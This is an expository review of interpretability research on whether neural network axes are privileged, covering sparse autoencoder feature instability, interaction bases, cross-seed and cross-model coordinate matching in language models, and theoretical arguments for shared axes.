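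In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons look selective partly because the model sorts tokens among experts before the neurons process them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that responds only to medical terms is less remarkable if its expert receives mostly medical text. But inneratom-ai didn't test this in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

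Descriptions could also fail on text unlike the passages used to write them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing them on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. These tests are reasonable because people who study a model for safety care most about how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

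### Dictionaries of learned features

We could label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. These features are the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. Training reduces the squared length of the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. The dictionary can contain many more directions than the stream has coordinates, so it can represent features in superposition.

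SAE features also depend less on the stream's axes, because rotating the whole dictionary along with the stream doesn't change which text a feature fires on or how long the error is. But if we stretch the values in a copy of an attention head, an error in one direction could count for much more than in the original, and an SAE trained on that copy might learn different features.

Even without a stretch, training an SAE doesn't always produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The overlap was lower for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active than for those that penalise activity.

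The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs contain some features that smaller ones miss altogether. They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, and it often split a feature into simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. "Einstein" may be a good description of the original feature, but we have no way to decide whether to count it as one feature or several.

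This freedom differs from a gauge transformation because two dictionaries don't give exactly the same reconstruction. But if their reconstructions are about equally good, reconstruction quality gives no reason to prefer one dictionary's labels to the other's. By contrast, neurons are part of the trained model, so two researchers who study the same model will find the same neurons.

A group of features could be stable even when its members are not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper by Gerasimov and colleagues titled *Unstable features, reproducible subspaces*. Suppose two SAEs cover the same plane in the residual stream, each with a different pair of directions. It would then be better to label the plane than any of the four directions.

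SAEs can also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of false findings from several interpretability methods, including SAEs, on networks with random weights. It recommends treating an explanation as an estimate and asking whether the data could determine a unique answer. The differences between seeds suggest that the data often can't determine a unique answer for a single SAE feature.

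SAE features can still be useful. They did as well as neurons in the agreement circuits, and a feature that changes the output in a predictable way has a real effect even if another dictionary lacks it. But Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should compare new dictionaries with plain neurons, which need no extra training. Replacing the model's vectors with an SAE's reconstructions also leaves an error that the features don't explain. In the agreement experiments, the SAE circuits could include this error as a separate unit, while the neuron circuits had no such error.

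### Axes defined by the computation

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to define axes that don't depend on the network's original coordinates. Their interaction basis takes into account how the activations vary over the data and how strongly each direction affects later layers.

The first step rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Let Σ be the average of hhᵀ over the data. The rescaled vector is z = Σ^(−1/2)h, and the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. If someone else uses the coordinates Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, their average is AΣAᵀ. Their rescaled vector is Qz, with

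Q = (AΣAᵀ)^(−1/2) A Σ^(1/2)

Multiplying Q by its transpose gives the identity, so Q is a rotation. The arbitrary stretch has disappeared, and only an arbitrary rotation remains.

The second step removes the rotation. Some directions in the rescaled space affect the next layer more than others, and we can choose axes in order of this effect. These axes rotate with z, so both researchers get the same list of coordinates, apart from signs, provided no two axes have equal effects. They also need to agree on how to measure effects in the next layer, which they can do by starting from the output and working backwards.

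In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq and colleagues tested a version of this method. On small networks for modular addition and image classification, it found features that were more relevant to the computation than principal components and interacted more sparsely. It gave no substantial improvement on language models. Superposition is one possible reason, because the method can't produce more axes than the space has dimensions. Three colours in two dimensions would still have to share two axes, even though the method would give every researcher the same two.

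## Whether independently trained models share the same axes

Bushnaq and colleagues' method gives two researchers the same axes because both start from the same trained network. It isn't guaranteed to give the same axes for networks trained from different random weights. One network might represent French along a single axis, while another spreads it over hundreds.

### Matching coordinates between two models

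To look for shared axes, researchers run the same sentences through two models and record how each coordinate varies from sentence to sentence. For each coordinate of the target model, they find the source model's coordinate that correlates most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They then rotate the source model's states at random and search again. A rotation preserves every distance between states, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the matches would be about as good after the rotation as before.

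Suppose two models each have a coordinate F for French and a coordinate G for Go code, and that F and G vary independently and by equal amounts. Each coordinate correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other model, so the average correlation is 1. The 53-degree rotation turns the source model's coordinates into 0.6F − 0.8G and 0.8F + 0.6G. The strongest correlation with F is now 0.8, and so is the strongest with G if we ignore its sign, so the average falls to 0.8. If the source model's axes had been a random mixture to begin with, a further rotation would make no difference on average. This is always the case for two physicists who choose their colour axes independently.

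With hundreds of candidates, some coordinate will correlate well by chance. Researchers therefore choose the partners using one set of sentences and measure the correlations on another.

Several target coordinates may share a partner. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of units in image networks, also tested one-to-one matching, where each unit can be matched only once. For many units, both rules gave the same partner. But if one network has six similar filters and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Allowing shared partners avoids this and also works for models of different widths.

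### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the looser rule to 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba. The largest has 3 billion parameters. Mamba is not a transformer, but it also has a residual stream. For each of 627 sentences, the researchers averaged the stream's states over its tokens. They left out the first token because in most models its state was orders of magnitude larger than the others.

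They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. On average, matched coordinates had a correlation of 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The correlation was higher in the original axes for all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021. Partial rotations gave correlations in between. The two Pythia models matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

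A second comparison matched the models against recordings from people who read the same sentences in a brain scanner. The scanner divided the brain into 2 mm cubes called voxels, and the researchers used reliable voxels from regions that respond to language. Rotating the models' axes lowered the average correlation by 17% in one experiment, from 0.065 to 0.054, and by 27% in the other, from 0.071 to 0.052. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. Noise in the recordings limits how high these correlations can be. Even the chosen voxels had average correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13 with their own responses to the same sentences in another session.

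The third comparison used linguistic features as targets. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and others were people's ratings of words.

| Feature | Average fall after rotation | Models whose score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
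| Links between words and the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional tone of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

### The best rotation

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best matches. This rotation gave better matches than the original axes for every model and every kind of target. When they included all the voxels in the language regions, the scores were as follows.

| Axes | First brain experiment | Second brain experiment |
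|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Original | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Best rotation found | 0.057 | 0.067 |

The original axes score about a third of the way from random axes to the best ones. They fall much further short of the best for the linguistic features, where a single rotation fitted to 16 tasks gave average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78.

The best rotation's high scores show that the models represent the features in the 16 tasks along directions, most of which run between the stored axes. This doesn't mean that every model has a hidden set of true axes. The tasks involve 23 labels and ratings in total, and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates, so a rotation can point a separate axis at each one. The best rotation is close to a set of 23 probes at right angles to one another.

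The original axes do concentrate the information, though. De Varda and colleagues fitted formulas that predict each feature from a weighted sum of all the coordinates. They measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. In every model it was higher in the original axes than in random rotations. They suggest that this concentration could reduce interference between features, but they didn't test that. The model's later layers may also use the same information differently from the researchers' formulas.

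### When the shared axes appear

To find out when the gap arises, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. The models in each pair were the same size but had different random seeds and saw the data in a different order. Before training, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 across five model sizes, which is too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of training, it averaged 0.014 and had grown at every size. Most of the growth came after step 30,000 of 143,000.

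In every model size except the smallest, the matching score peaked by about step 2,000 and then dropped, while the gap kept growing slowly. So the gap didn't grow simply because the models were becoming more alike. Training must therefore produce most of the gap, and the architecture contributes little at the start.

De Varda and colleagues name Adam as one possible cause. They also suggest that some stream coordinates may receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons. If similar neurons appear in separately trained models, the stream coordinates they write to would be similar too.

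### How much the gap shows

The evidence for the direction of the effect is fairly strong. The effect appears for all three kinds of target, and it was positive on average at all four depths that de Varda and colleagues examined separately. The 12 model pairs are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be, because every pair includes Pythia-160M and a peculiarity of that model could affect them all. The comparisons with brains and linguistic features don't have this problem.

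However, the effect is small. A correlation of 0.27 means a coordinate's best partner accounts for only about 7% of its variation, compared with about 6% after rotation. Much of the score probably survives rotation because a few strong directions account for a large part of the variation in the states, and almost any axis partly overlaps with each of them. For example, every coordinate in the late layers of the largest GPT-2 shares one such direction. We can therefore infer little about any single coordinate in one model from a description of a typical stream coordinate in another.

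The average also doesn't distinguish slight alignment across all coordinates from close alignment in a few. The outlier coordinates are natural candidates for close alignment, since many target coordinates can be matched to the same partner. But the timing is evidence against outliers as the main cause of the gap. Macocco and colleagues found that most of Pythia's outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, long before most of the gap did. That study examined the last layer of a much larger Pythia model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

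### Different seeds and random rotations

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) seems to show that independently trained models share no axes. McCann compared nine Pythia models trained from different seeds, each with 70 million parameters and 512 stream coordinates. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's states and applied it to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average state. McCann then fitted a single rotation R to each pair of models to bring their states as close together as possible. After this rotation, the same autoencoder recovered 85 to 99% of the variance.

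McCann concludes that the models' bases differ by a uniformly random rotation. If this were exactly true, rotating one of the bases again would make no difference, and de Varda and colleagues would have found no gap.

Most of McCann's tests can't establish whether independently trained models share the same axes, because they would give nearly the same results if the models had identical axes in a different order. An autoencoder trained on coordinates in one order would fail on coordinates in another, and a fitted rotation could restore the original order, since every permutation belongs to O(d).

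The same problem affects McCann's distance between R and the identity matrix, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The average was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give about √(2 × 512) = 32.00. A random reordering leaves about one coordinate in place, so its distance is about √(2 × 511) = 31.97. McCann also examined the eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles by which it turns different planes. They spread evenly around a circle, as they do for random rotations, but those of a random reordering are almost as even.

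The distance from R to the nearest permutation was 29.6. It would be zero if the models differed only in the order of their coordinates, so most of their axes clearly don't correspond one to one. The distance from R to the identity was 32.0. McCann attributes the 7% drop to the search over permutations, because even a random rotation lies closer to the nearest permutation than to the identity. A slight preference for shared axes would change the distance to the nearest permutation only a little.

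The claim that only a rotation separates the models is also too strong. In a small transformer that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the autoencoder reconstructed 94 to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same average and covariances as real states, so a good reconstruction mainly shows that the large directions of variation match. Even after rotation, the activity of only 15 to 51% of the autoencoder's features, depending on the layer, correlated above 0.5 between the two Pythia models.

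Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. In the middle layers, the dictionary directions of separately trained autoencoders had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 across seeds, without any rotation. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would give best cosines of about 0.2. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many directions barely moved during training.

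### Coordinates that models inherit

Axes can also match because one model descends from another. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney matched the coordinates of base models one-to-one with those of their further-trained versions, allowing sign flips. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index. For several other pairs, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and its instruction-following version, the figure was 100%.

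This agreement arises because the later model starts from the earlier one's weights, and further training mostly leaves each coordinate where it was. The match can therefore help identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and all of its coordinates matched that model's at the same index, compared with 91.5% for the coding version, a sibling of its parent, and 0.2% for the older Qwen2-1.5B.

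Tools that depend on one model's coordinates can also work on related models. Sweeney trained an adapter on the mathematics version and attached it to the base model without changing the adapter's indices. The base model then classified the sentiment of film reviews with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 54.9% without an adapter.

Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 come from separate pretraining runs, and they share far fewer axes. Sweeney counted a pair of coordinates as stable only if each was the other's best match, with the same sign, on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and programming tasks.

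| Models | Coordinates | Stable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 15 |
| Two separately trained TinyLlama models | 2,048 | 10 |

The count for the 1.5B models also required agreement on a fourth set of text. These numbers are small, but if the partners were random, we would expect almost no coordinate to have the same partner on all three kinds of text.

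Sweeney also tested whether the stable coordinates have similar effects across models. In ten of the 28 pairs from the 0.5B models, the two coordinates ran in opposite directions. For each of these pairs, Sweeney pushed one coordinate up and its partner in the other model down, both by eight standard deviations. The resulting changes in the two models' logits had an average correlation of 0.185. Pushing both up gave −0.010, and pushing a random coordinate instead gave 0.022. The partners' effects are therefore related, though far from identical.

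No map of all the coordinates worked well between generations. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map to the two 1.5B models and measured the share of variance each predicted on new text. Signed permutations scored −0.72, which is worse than guessing the average. A general rotation scored 0.15 and an unrestricted linear map 0.47. A rotation matches these models much less closely than it matches McCann's Pythia seeds, so they differ in more than their choice of axes.

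### One picture that fits all three results

Suppose two models with 512 coordinates share 16 axes in a different order, and a random rotation relates the other 496 dimensions. The full rotation's distance from the identity would still be about 32, so it would look random in McCann's test. A permutation of all the coordinates would fail to align the models, as Sweeney found, because 496 of them have no counterpart in the other model. A search for stable pairs would still find some of the 16 shared axes.

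If 16 of the 512 coordinates were shared, and their correlation with their partners was 0.9 before rotation and 0.25 after, they would raise the average matching score by only 0.65 × 16/512 ≈ 0.02, about the gap that de Varda and colleagues measured. We can't confirm from these numbers that only a few coordinates are shared, because a slight alignment of every coordinate could produce the same average and the three studies used different models. Still, a nearly random overall rotation is compatible with a small but reliable preference for the stored axes.

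Agreement between base models and their descendants doesn't show that training from scratch would produce the same axes again, because these models share a starting point. The growing gap between separately seeded Pythia models is evidence of convergence, because the models in each pair started from unrelated weights.

### Image networks and sensory cortex

Two 2023 papers on image networks reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal matched the units of networks trained from different seeds and found that the networks don't converge on a single basis. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely improved the match. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. *Soft Matching Distance* compared convolutional networks with different seeds, architectures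 and training images, and found that their axes align better than chance.

Both results can be right because the baselines differ. Two untrained networks may match well for uninteresting reasons, perhaps because many random filters respond mainly to overall brightness. *Soft Matching Distance* compared each trained network with rotated versions of itself, which are the fairer baseline for deciding whether the axes matter because they contain the same information and differ only in their axes. But an above-chance match falls far short of the unique basis that Brown and colleagues were looking for.

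Brown and colleagues also found that the axes of two networks agree more closely when the networks share their first blocks. They copied these blocks from one network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. The second network therefore inherited part of its basis, as a model's descendants do. Two shared blocks were enough to improve the match in the later layers considerably, both in ConvNeXt networks and in vision transformers (transformers that process images).

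In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that axes were consistent between individuals' brains, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage than other axes would.

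Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, consider why high-level sensory areas have privileged axes. The biological importance of faces, places and food could help explain why neurons there respond selectively to them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because artificial networks share axes too and have no biological needs.

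De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes are much closer to the best rotation in image networks and sensory cortex than in language models. They suggest that language requires a model to reuse the same state for grammar, word meaning and reasoning, so it can't give each feature its own axis. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. The image networks were convolutional, and units in such networks usually pass through a function like ReLU. In the language models, de Varda and colleagues measured the residual stream, which has no such function. A fairer comparison would use the MLP neurons of language models.

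### Why hard tasks could force axes to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a mathematical reason for networks to share axes. They start from the older idea that a harder task has fewer solutions, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble one another. They prove that, under certain conditions, the individual units of two networks must match if the networks resemble each other even loosely.

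Two networks loosely resemble each other if a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, turns one network's states into the other's. Suppose such a map exists both just before one layer's ReLUs and just before the next layer's ReLUs. A ReLU's output changes slope as its input passes through zero, so the layer's output has a kink there. A linear map can stretch or rotate a kink but can't remove it, so the two networks must have kinks for the same inputs. Each network's kinks occur where one of its own coordinates is zero, so the two networks' coordinates must match, apart from their order and scale.

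This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that their inputs cross zero on real data and the next layer reads their outputs. Yamins and Nayebi write m for the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given design can solve the task to the required accuracy. If the layer has d units, then

share of matching axes ≥ m/d

If a task needs at least 600 of the 1,000 units in a layer, at least 60% of the axes must match. Harder tasks need more units, which raises this minimum.

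A second theorem assumes only that the networks agree up to a linear map at the last layer, rather than that they resemble each other at every layer. The match then extends backwards one layer at a time, provided each layer is minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant units. The result can also fail for a vanishingly small part of all possible weights.

It is unclear how closely real networks meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi prove approximate versions of their result for networks that resemble each other imperfectly, but they don't calculate the constants needed to predict the match for a particular model. They also acknowledge that training might favour the exceptional weights, though they see no reason to expect it.

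Results for MLP neurons suggest that language models are far from the ideal case. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to compare models trained from five different seeds. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had close counterparts across the seeds. The figure depends on how close a match is required, but it is low given that the architecture singles out these neurons' axes. The models may have many redundant neurons, or they may not be similar enough for the theorem to guarantee more matches.

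In transformers, the theorem covers MLP neurons and whole attention heads, but not the coordinates inside a head, which can change freely. It also doesn't cover the residual stream, where two models may agree up to a linear map without sharing any axes. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision transformers in a 2025 study. In their view, Kapoor and colleagues looked at residual stream coordinates and so missed the axes that do match.

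The small gap that de Varda and colleagues found in the stream therefore needs another explanation. If their suggestion about MLP neurons is right, the theory would apply to the stream indirectly, because the stream would pick up some of the neurons' axes without having a nonlinear function of its own. One could test this by checking whether the stream coordinates that have the closest partners in other models receive most of their input from neurons that also have close partners.

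Nonlinear functions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Robinson (2025) found that whether networks develop specialised neurons like those in the brain depends on how they are trained, not strictly on their architecture. Pythia is consistent with this, because the gap grew during training while the architecture stayed the same.
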